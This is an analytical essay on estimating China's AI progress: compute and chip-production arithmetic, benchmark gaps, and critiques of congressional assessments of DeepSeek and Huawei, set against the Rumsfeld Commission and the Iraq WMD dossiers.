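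Estimating chip production requires finding the scarcest component. A fast AI chip needs both a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed the processor data. The semiconductor analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China had obtained 13 million memory stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at roughly eight stacks each. They expected China's main memory maker to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, however many processors Chinese factories could make.

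Satellite images show buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment. Engineers can use these to estimate how many megawatts a data center can use, and therefore roughly how many chips it could run.

### From megawatts to training compute

Suppose satellite images suggest that a Chinese data center can draw about 200 megawatts. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site could hold about 100,000 chips. If those chips are Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, each can perform at most 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

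Analysts still have to estimate how many of the chips one training run uses, how close they come to their maximum speed, and how long the run lasts. The inputs below are invented but plausible.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the site | 67,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of chips used for the run | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of maximum speed achieved | 20% | 30% | 45% |
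| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 135 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.35 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 × 10²⁶ |

The central estimate is 100,000 chips × 70% × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 30% × 7.8 million seconds, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and half its estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025.

The highest figure in the table is 23 times the lowest, but both extremes are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. Each input could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Taking the logarithms of these factors, adding their squares, taking the square root of the total, and converting back from logarithms gives a combined factor of about 2.2, or a range of roughly 0.7 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each input's range has a 90% chance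 of containing the true value, the combined range does too.

The table also shows how a worst-case error can build up unnoticed. An analyst who picks the high value for every input, because each choice seems prudent, will report almost five times the central estimate. He would conclude that China could carry out a larger training run than that of Grok 4, Grok 3's successor, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Always picking the low value would instead lead him to underestimate what China could do.

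Even an exact compute figure would be a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for V3. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, Grok 3 scores 138.7 and the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5. An analyst who had only satellite pictures of the two companies' data centers would have badly underestimated DeepSeek.

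### How far behind Chinese models are

Testing avoids this problem. CAISI and Epoch AI both compare models across many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models only on hacking skills. The results differ, partly because the testers compare different things.

| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
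| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | The best Chinese and American models on a broad index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
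| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026 | China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

How capable a model appears depends heavily on the tests chosen. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Both sets of results can be accurate because the gap between V4 Pro and American models varies by test. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics contest, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

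CAISI combined these results with a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on the assumption that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Every additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

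CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls meant to slow China down, so it has some incentive to find that China is behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. The article contrasts CAISI's widening gap with the fairly steady gap on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which protects well against picking convenient ones later, but not against picking subjects in which American models happen to be strong.

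AISI found that Chinese models are catching up with American ones in hacking. It had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the Chinese models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

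In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on a popular coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Days later, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it had scored 32.2% in a joint British and American hacking test, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. An official who saw only one of these results could conclude that China had caught up or that it was hopelessly behind, depending on which result it was.

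Converting scores into months adds another uncertainty, because scores rise in jumps as new models are released and an American model rarely has the same score as the Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three solutions: match the Chinese model to the next American model above it, match it to the next one below, or compare smooth trend lines. The choice of method can affect the estimate as much as the data does. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at eight index points and four months. But at the long-run pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier, eight points would take about seven months.

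Percentages are even easier to misread. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. These are differences in scores, and a small difference can represent many months of work. In late November the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model scored 47.

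The best broad comparisons put public Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind American ones. It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips elsewhere in Asia and because American companies are blocking distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If they do use it, they will probably find it harder to overtake the models they copy than to follow them closely.

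### The dispute over Huawei's chips

The sharpest public disagreement was over chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that China could make about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At a hearing on June 12 that year, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, whether this was the government's formal projection and whether it covered only Huawei's chips or all Chinese ones. Kessler answered that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips would be "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

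Three months later, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside its chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of American export controls. It was using this stockpile while its Chinese supplier, SMIC, increased production.

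The two sides may have been counting different things. If Kessler meant only chips that Huawei could make from Chinese dies, he could have been right about production while Huawei shipped many more. But this explains only part of the disagreement, because Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910C chips and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, although Huawei would not have enough memory to finish them all.

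Later evidence has not produced an agreed count. The Wire China obtained a report in which Nvidia told the Trump administration that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia wanted permission to sell its own chips in China, so it had reason to make Huawei look strong. It did no new modeling and cited outside estimates, including those of SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' work, so its figure does not independently confirm theirs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports export controls, described 800,000 as "double the highest public estimates", although Patel and colleagues had published a slightly higher figure three months earlier.

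The official figure probably understated how many chips Huawei delivered, perhaps by a factor of four. But Washington was right that Huawei remained far behind. McGuire calculated that even 800,000 Huawei 910C chips would equal only 5.3% of the processing power Nvidia produced in 2025. According to The Wire China, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and about half that share after adjusting for their lower performance.

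An agency that repeated Kessler's figure could have underestimated Huawei's output, and one that compared Nvidia's figure of one million with American chip sales without adjusting for performance would have exaggerated the threat. A careful estimate would have counted dies made in China, dies bought abroad and finished chips separately, converted the total into computing power, and given a range. The difference between 200,000 and 805,000 chips is about as large as the margin of error in the training calculation above.

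### What public evidence misses

Every measured gap between Chinese and American models is based on models that outsiders can use. A laboratory may withhold its best model for months of testing, or use it only for its own research. American companies do this too, so adding a few months to China's public position does not give the real gap. Analysts need to estimate separately the chance that China has a hidden program far ahead of its public models, and test scores are only a starting point for that estimate.

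Unpublished training methods are even harder to detect. Outsiders would probably first notice one when a laboratory released a model much better than its apparent compute could explain. By then the laboratory might have had the method for a year.

Companies and governments also choose what to reveal and when. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor while the American commerce secretary was visiting China. The processor was real, but the timing encouraged people to conclude that export controls had failed. Conversely, a laboratory could release a mediocre model to hide a better one. Analysts should therefore give more weight to evidence that outsiders can test or that a company did not choose to publish, such as its electricity use.

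Access to Chinese information is also shrinking. In 2023 the main database of Chinese academic papers stopped giving many foreign subscribers access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service, so outsiders can test it but cannot inspect its weights or easily work out how much computing power its training required. If other Chinese laboratories do the same, their models will be as hard to examine as American ones.

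Analysts could easily misread this silence as a sign of a secret breakthrough or of a slowdown in Chinese research. Before drawing either conclusion, they should check whether all Chinese researchers in a field have disappeared from public view or only those at one laboratory. If the whole field has disappeared, the reason is probably a new rule, but silence from a single laboratory is more suspicious. That comparison requires a record of what was public before, which is a good reason to save Chinese websites every day, as the commissioners recommended in 2005.

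## Congressional assessments of Chinese AI

Congressional commissions and committees publish their own assessments of Chinese AI, often with policy recommendations in the same document. ICD 203 binds only the intelligence agencies, so these bodies don't have to rate their sources, say how likely their judgments are, or consider other explanations.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress each year on the security implications of trade with China. Its members receive classified briefings, some from the intelligence agencies, according to the commission's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has elected members from both parties and can press American companies for documents.

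### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The plan would give leading AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear contracts, and the defense secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating.

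The chapter behind this recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), reports that China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also reports that China planned to increase its total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and that the share of the world's elite AI researchers working in China rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022.

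But the commission found that China was having "mixed success". The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Industry insiders thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman said they were at least two years behind. Some analysts thought the best Chinese models had nearly caught up with GPT-4, but OpenAI was already working on its successor.

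None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. Critics noticed that the commission mentioned AGI only in its recommendations, but one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward it. China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 is weak evidence of this, because a country could lead in factory robots and medical software without trying to build AGI.

Critics also found basic mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. A more serious problem is its definition of AGI, which covers systems "as good as or better than" humans in every kind of thinking but also requires them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A government could not use this definition to tell when it had won the race. A reviewer who worked in AI would probably have caught all three mistakes.

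The commission could reply that its recommendation did not depend on what China was doing. It argued that whoever led in key technologies would tip the balance of power, and on that view the United States should build AGI first even if nobody else is trying. This position is coherent, but it is a judgment about the value of AGI, not an assessment of China. Readers who see the word "racing" in a report on China will assume that the commission has evidence of a Chinese competitor. Beijing might also read the recommendation as a reason to start racing.

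The commission made it easy for readers to make a worst-case error, though it did not quite make one itself, because it did not say that China was close to AGI. Readers knew that its members had received classified briefings and might have assumed that the missing evidence was secret.

### How the commission later described China's aims

The recommendation stayed in public debate longer than most in government reports. In February 2025 two commissioners discussed it with Axios (2025), which called the commission's annual report a roadmap for Congress.

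For its next report, released in November 2025, the commission held six public hearings with 50 witnesses and posted the transcripts (*2025 Annual Report to Congress*, 2025). None of the hearing titles mentioned AI. The subjects included manufacturing, energy, space and supply chains. The commission described a Chinese industrial base in which progress in one sector speeds up progress in the next.

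The commission's fullest account of Chinese aims is a March 2026 staff paper, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). It argues that Beijing wants to spread AI through its economy, especially in factories, logistics and robotics, and that the factories then produce data companies can use to improve their models. On this account, China expects to gain its lead through widespread use rather than one breakthrough model.

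Luong also points out that translations can mislead anyone who searches Chinese documents for evidence of an AGI race. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". In Chinese documents it means AI that can do many kinds of work, without necessarily matching human intelligence. An analyst who relied on translations could find dozens of official references to "AGI" and conclude that Beijing had adopted Silicon Valley's goal.

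The spending figures fit her account. Four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion by one estimate. A footnote gives another estimate for China, as high as $98 billion. The largest American training run she lists used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. But China might want AGI and be unable to afford the American approach. She calls it "an open question" whether its strategy reflects preference or necessity.

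If China prefers widespread use, extra chips would mostly go to factories and customers, but if it is only making the best of a shortage, a large new supply could quickly produce the race the commission had assumed. Luong had testified to the commission as an outside expert before the 2024 report and later joined its staff, which may be one reason its work on AI improved.

### What the Select Committee claimed about DeepSeek

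In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which the House Select Committee on the CCP released on April 16, makes four main claims in its executive summary.

| Claim | Main source | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company | None given in the summary | None; stated as fact |
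| It secretly alters answers to fit Communist Party propaganda | Chinese law, which requires this | None; stated as fact |
| It used unlawful distillation to copy American models | American AI companies | "Highly likely" |
| It runs on Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands now restricted from export to China | SemiAnalysis, the research firm | "Appears" and "reportedly" |

The data claim refers to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecommunications provider that Washington has barred from operating in the United States, according to CTech. The connection is a good reason to keep the app off government phones, but it does not show that Chinese intelligence officers have read anyone's messages, and the summary gives no example of them doing so.

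The censorship claim has better support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already reported that Chinese companies must give regulators 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models will refuse to answer, about half of them on political subjects. In a later letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP overstated a finding by the security company CrowdStrike, which had found that R1 wrote less secure code for certain users but could not determine why. The committee acknowledged that the cause was unknown, but said in the same sentence that the finding "demonstrates" that the model changes its output for enemies of the Party. An unintended association in R1's training data could produce the same result.

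Mintz (2025) reports that the distillation claim came from American companies, which told the committee they had "high confidence" in it. These companies are well placed to know because they can see who uses their models, but they also compete with DeepSeek. "Highly likely" is not one of ICD 203's terms, though British analysts use it to mean about 80–90%. The committee applied the phrase both to whether DeepSeek used American models' answers and to whether doing so was illegal. These are separate questions, because breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily a crime. In the accompanying press release, the committee dropped the uncertainty and stated that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

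The chip claim changed even more as people repeated it. According to Asia Times, SemiAnalysis wrote on January 31 that it believed DeepSeek had "access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs", a family of Nvidia chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP said in a press release that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", which the company might have obtained by evading export controls. A company can have access to chips without using them all to develop one model.

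The types of chip matter too. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* breaks the total into 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s. Nvidia had designed the H20 and H800 to be legal to sell in China, and any A100s that DeepSeek's owners bought before the 2022 controls would also have been legal. The 10,000 H100s, a sixth of the total, are therefore the strongest reason to suspect smuggling. The committee's phrase "currently restricted" was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that DeepSeek had broken the rules to get most of its chips. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing.

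DeepSeek's own figures are consistent with these, though they look very different. It reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, which 10,000 chips could have completed in under 12 days. At $2 an hour, that single training run would cost about $5.6 million, while SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on all the servers it owned. In congressional testimony, Allen rejected the popular conclusion that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. Someone who compared only the $5.6 million with American budgets would have badly overestimated DeepSeek's efficiency, and perhaps underestimated how much hardware it had.

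Later evidence has strengthened some of the committee's claims. In 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, told the Commerce Department that Nvidia's documents showed the company had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. If so, DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips, but it may have obtained them all legally. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also described large distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories, which makes the committee's claim about R1 more plausible, although most of that activity came later.

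The summary opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, who says the U.S. lead is "closer to three months" than to 18. Epoch AI measured an average gap of about seven months. Under ICD 203, analysts would have had to describe the executive's access and motives, and would probably not have opened with the quotation.

### Scoring the documents

The table below scores both bodies' work against four of ICD 203's standards. A score of 0 means the work did not meet the standard, 1 means it partly met it, and 2 means it met it well. The commission's AGI recommendation has its own column because it differs so much from the rest of its chapter. The committee's score covers its executive summary, the part lawmakers are most likely to read.

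| Standard | Commission's chapter on AI | Commission's AGI recommendation | Committee's executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | 2: detailed notes, with warnings about old data and company claims | 0: no source for a race | 1: names one research firm, but relies on an anonymous executive and gives no sources for most findings |
| Express and explain uncertainty | 1: reports differing views of China's lag, but gives no odds | 0: none expressed | 1: qualifies two of four findings, without saying why |
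| Separate evidence from assumptions | 1: lists the obstacles China faces, but assumes an early lead will last | 0: assumes that China is racing | 0: treats copying as theft and current chip rules as if they had always applied |
| Consider alternatives | 1: explains how China might fail, but not what else it might want | 0: none | 0: no innocent explanation for the chips |
| Total out of 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

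The scores are illustrative, and Marcoci and colleagues found that a single rater's scores are not very reliable. The committee's full report would score better on sourcing because it names SemiAnalysis, as CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* also notes. The recommendation's main problem is that it presented a factual claim about China as part of a policy proposal, so nobody had to defend the claim. For that reason it is scored here as an estimate, though this may seem unfair.

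Under ICD 203, the missing estimate might have read like this:

> China's government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. We do not know whether this goal includes building AGI. Its published plans focus on industrial and military uses, but they might not reveal a secret decision to build AGI. We would take that possibility more seriously if China moved many of its best chips and researchers into one closed program.

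If Congress had read this, it could still have funded an AGI program, but it would have known that it was doing so for AGI's possible benefits or as a precaution, not because anyone had found a Chinese program.

### Two witnesses, one hearing

On April 16, 2026, exactly a year after its DeepSeek report, the Select Committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Two of the witnesses gave very different accounts of China's progress.

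Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and were not trying to achieve AGI. Chan (2026) acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, but said that China's AI industry as a whole was competing mainly on efficiency, widespread use and robots. Hardware budgets support his view: Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

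Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's agenda, described China as an adversary that hoped to overtake the United States by 2030 and increasingly relied on theft. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) called Chinese AI development "largely founded" on distillation. He cited Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

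His best evidence of theft was the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology. Because a jury examined the evidence and heard a defense, the conviction is much stronger support than a competitor's accusation. It does not show how much other Chinese companies have stolen, or how much the documents helped anyone.

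Mahmood was less convincing in arguing that only distillation could explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind. Chinese engineers who learned from American research papers would also tend to lag behind. The gap has not been especially steady either, since Epoch AI found that it ranged from four to 14 months. Mahmood later conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI, which is difficult to reconcile with calling it the foundation.

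Chan thought distillation was a serious concern but could improve models only so much. He pointed to Chinese innovations that American researchers recognize, such as DeepSeek's method for processing long texts more efficiently. These are good evidence that Chinese laboratories can do original work. His claim about Beijing's goals is harder to check because it relies mostly on published plans and visible spending. He did not estimate the likelihood of a secret program, and he stated without qualification what Luong had left partly open.

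Both witnesses thought that Chinese models were several months behind and that Chinese companies had copied American ones. They disagreed mainly about what would happen if the copying stopped. Once American companies block distillation, Chinese models should fall much further behind if Mahmood is right, or slow down somewhat but keep advancing if Chan is. Analysts could test this over the next year, but they would have to allow for changes in China's access to chips, which could also widen the gap.

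Mahmood's account also gives some reason to doubt a secret Chinese breakthrough, since laboratories that depend on distillation would struggle to overtake the models they copy. Stealing a model's weights, however, would let China run an American model at once. Mahmood cited a report in which insiders said that foreign states regularly steal weights. If this is true, tests of China's public models greatly understate what its government can use. But unnamed insiders are thin evidence for such an important claim, and an agency should look for confirmation before basing an estimate on it.

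### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress has turned to outsiders before because it thought the intelligence agencies were complacent. In a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies judged that no new country would develop a missile in the next 15 years that could reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress distrusted this conclusion and created a nine-member commission, chaired by former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, to review the threat.

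In its report of July 15, 1998, the commission unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commissioners went beyond what the secret intelligence available to them proved, and asked what a determined government could achieve if it had foreign help and was willing to accept unreliable missiles.

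On August 31, less than seven weeks later, North Korea launched a three-stage Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan. The third stage failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts had not known that the rocket had a third stage. The launch made the commission look prophetic, because it had correctly judged that North Korea could advance faster than the agencies expected and hide important work.

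The commission's timetable looks worse in retrospect. North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, 19 years after the report, and Iran had still not tested one by then. The 1995 estimate's forecast was correct for its full 15 years, although the agencies had overlooked real possibilities in reaching it. The commission was therefore better at finding weaknesses in the agencies' reasoning than at estimating when the threat would arrive.

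It probably helped that the commission, unlike Team B, included people with quite different views, among them the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent critic of missile defense. Their agreement was stronger evidence than agreement among people who already shared a view of the threat. Supporters of missile defense nevertheless used the report to argue for building it soon, and many left out the words "of deciding to do so".

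Those words would matter as much in an AI estimate. Suppose a commission reports that a rival could build a decisive AI system within 18 months of deciding to try. If there is a 20% chance that the rival has already decided, and a 30% chance that it would then finish on time, the chance of such a system within 18 months is about 6%. A newspaper might leave out the condition and report that the rival is 18 months away.

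The agencies moved toward the commission's method in their next major estimate of missile threats, in 1999, which described what countries *could* build as well as what they would probably build. Some analysts objected that this gave implausible missiles too much prominence. Separating possible missiles from likely ones was still useful, as long as readers did not treat the possible ones as forecasts.

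### What these bodies are good for

The Select Committee published its DeepSeek report within three months of R1's release, when lawmakers were already discussing new export controls. A National Intelligence Estimate that arrived a year later might have been more careful but of little use. Congressional bodies can also obtain evidence that an intelligence agency might not have, such as Nvidia's records of its work with DeepSeek, and the DNI cannot fire members of Congress for publishing unwelcome conclusions.

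The greatest advantage of congressional assessments is probably that they are public, because errors in a secret estimate might go unchallenged for years. Critics could find the commission's mistakes because anyone could read its report. Readers could compare the committee's chip claim with what SemiAnalysis had written, and Nvidia could answer in public. At the 2026 hearing, members heard Chan dispute much of Mahmood's explanation on the same day.

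Openness corrects mistakes only if the correction reaches the people who heard the original claim. Many more people probably heard that China was racing toward AGI than read Luong's paper, and politicians have little incentive to admit that they overstated a threat. Underestimates can spread in the same way. A report that dismissed Chinese laboratories as copyists could lead Congress to overlook original work, and nobody would have to withdraw the report.

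Repeated claims can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Mahmood supported his claim about R1 by citing the committee's own 2025 conclusion, then said that independent reporting had corroborated it. Two of the articles he cited were about OpenAI's investigation of DeepSeek and a statement by the White House's AI adviser. OpenAI was one of the American companies accusing DeepSeek, so a reader could easily count its suspicion three times, in the committee's report, the press and the testimony.

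Congress could prevent much of this without slowing these bodies down. Each report could include a one-page table listing its main factual claims, the original source of each, the odds that it is true and the evidence that would change that estimate. Recommendations would go on a separate page. Commissioners could still recommend a race for AGI, but the table would show whether they had a source for the claim that China is racing.

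## Publishing intelligence, from the Iraq dossiers to Ukraine in 2022

Intelligence agencies mostly write for officials who, if they doubt a secret assessment, can ask who the source was and how he knew. When a government publishes an assessment, newspaper readers have no way to ask, and the agency could not safely answer them anyway. A judgment therefore tends to seem firmer after publication, even if the wording stays the same.

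The government also chooses what to publish. Suppose an agency has 20 reports on a rival's AI laboratory, of which six suggest a breakthrough and 14 suggest routine work. By publishing only the six, the government can make a breakthrough seem almost certain without printing anything false.

Officials use the term "strategic declassification" for releasing secret intelligence to influence an adversary, allies or the public. The practice can be honest and useful, but officials who have staked their reputations on a public claim will probably be slower to notice that it is wrong.

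### How 45 minutes became a headline

On September 24, 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew heavily on JIC assessments. No government had published the committee's work before. The dossier's most famous claim came from a single SIS report, in which an established source reported what a senior Iraqi officer had said.

| Where the claim appeared | What it was | What was missing |
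|---|---|---|
| SIS report, August 30 | Chemical and biological munitions could be with military units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes | The type of munitions |
| JIC assessment, September 9 | The same, introduced by "intelligence also indicates" | The analysts' belief that this meant battlefield weapons |
| Dossier, September 24 | Iraq's military could deploy the weapons within 45 minutes of a decision to do so | The lower figure, and any sign that the claim came from one secondhand report |
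| Tony Blair's foreword to the dossier | "Some of the WMD" could be ready within 45 minutes | The word "munitions" |
| The Sun, September 25 | "Brits 45 mins from doom" | The short range of the weapons: the article was about British people in Cyprus |

The Acronym Institute noted that the claim referred only to battlefield weapons. John Scarlett, then the JIC's chairman, later told an inquiry that he had taken it to mean mortar shells and similar small weapons. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, also knew this, but the government did not correct the headlines. Blair said he had not known it when Parliament voted for war in March 2003.

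An earlier draft of the main text said Iraq's forces "may be able" to deploy the weapons in 45 minutes. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, pointed out that this was weaker than the summary. Scarlett strengthened the main text instead of weakening the summary. Brian Jones's weapons experts accepted that the claim belonged in the dossier but wanted it to begin "intelligence suggests" rather than "we judge".

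The JIC had written the September 9 assessment partly for military planners. The dossier's readers were deciding whether to support a war, and nobody told them that the judgments were precautionary.

The dossier also left out the JIC's doubts that Iraq's aluminum tubes were suitable for centrifuges. In a passage quoted by Salon (2004), the Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that this omission materially strengthened the impression of a nuclear program. Blair told the House of Commons that the dossier was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". According to PBS (2004), the committee thought his description may have reinforced the impression that the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was.

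David Kelly, a Ministry of Defence weapons expert who had helped with part of the dossier, told a parliamentary committee in July 2003 that he was certain Iraq had a weapons program but put the chance that it had chemical weapons at about 30%. He said he had told many people this. He also considered the dossier a fair reflection of the intelligence, so even an expert could overlook how differently readers who did not know the odds would understand it.

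Corrections spread much more slowly than the claims did. In July 2003, SIS withdrew two reports, one of which had been important in the last stages of drafting the dossier. Blair and Hoon learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler Review a year later, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report. SIS also came to doubt the 45-minute report.

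### The American white paper and Powell's speech

American agencies published a white paper on Iraq's weapons on October 4, 2002, days after finishing the secret National Intelligence Estimate and about a week before Congress authorized the war. The two papers reached the same main conclusions, but the public one contained much less doubt.

The secret estimate began many of its judgments with "we judge" or "we assess". The white paper's editors removed these phrases, so opinions read as facts. They also dropped the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, and the Air Force intelligence chief's objection to the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

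The white paper mentioned that "some" specialists thought the aluminum tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the Energy Department's specialists, who knew the most about centrifuges. It also claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, although the State Department's analysts had found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. Nobody outside the government could compare the white paper with the estimate until July 2003, when the White House released the estimate's key judgments. Paul Pillar, who had helped produce the white paper, later said that its purpose was to strengthen the public case for war and that he regretted his part in it.

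Secretary of State Colin Powell was more careful than most, but his speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003 still contained serious errors. He spent several days at CIA headquarters cutting weak claims from a draft. His department's analysts objected to 38 items, and his team removed or changed 28. He then told the council that solid sources supported every statement he made. One of his four sources on mobile biological laboratories was the refugee whom American officers had not questioned. Another was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled a fabricator nine months earlier, in a notice that the people preparing the speech overlooked.

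Powell also showed satellite photographs of an Iraqi munitions site and identified a truck there as a decontamination vehicle. His own analysts had warned that it could be a water truck. The audience could see the pictures but had to trust the government's reading of them. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the council that the activity in the pictures could just as easily have been routine. If an official showed a photograph of a guarded Chinese data center and announced that the building housed a secret AI model, the public would likewise have to trust the official's reading.

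### The price in 2013

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Eight days later the British government published a letter to Prime Minister David Cameron from Jon Day, the JIC's chairman. The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. It had considered whether the opposition could have carried out or faked the attack, and found no plausible alternative. It expressed high confidence in all its judgments except why Syria had attacked at that moment.

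This was a much better document than the 2002 dossier because it was short, had no foreword by a politician, and let readers see which part was doubtful. But it contained almost none of the underlying intelligence, so readers still had to trust the JIC. The same evening the Commons rejected military action in principle by 285 votes to 272. Cameron said during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

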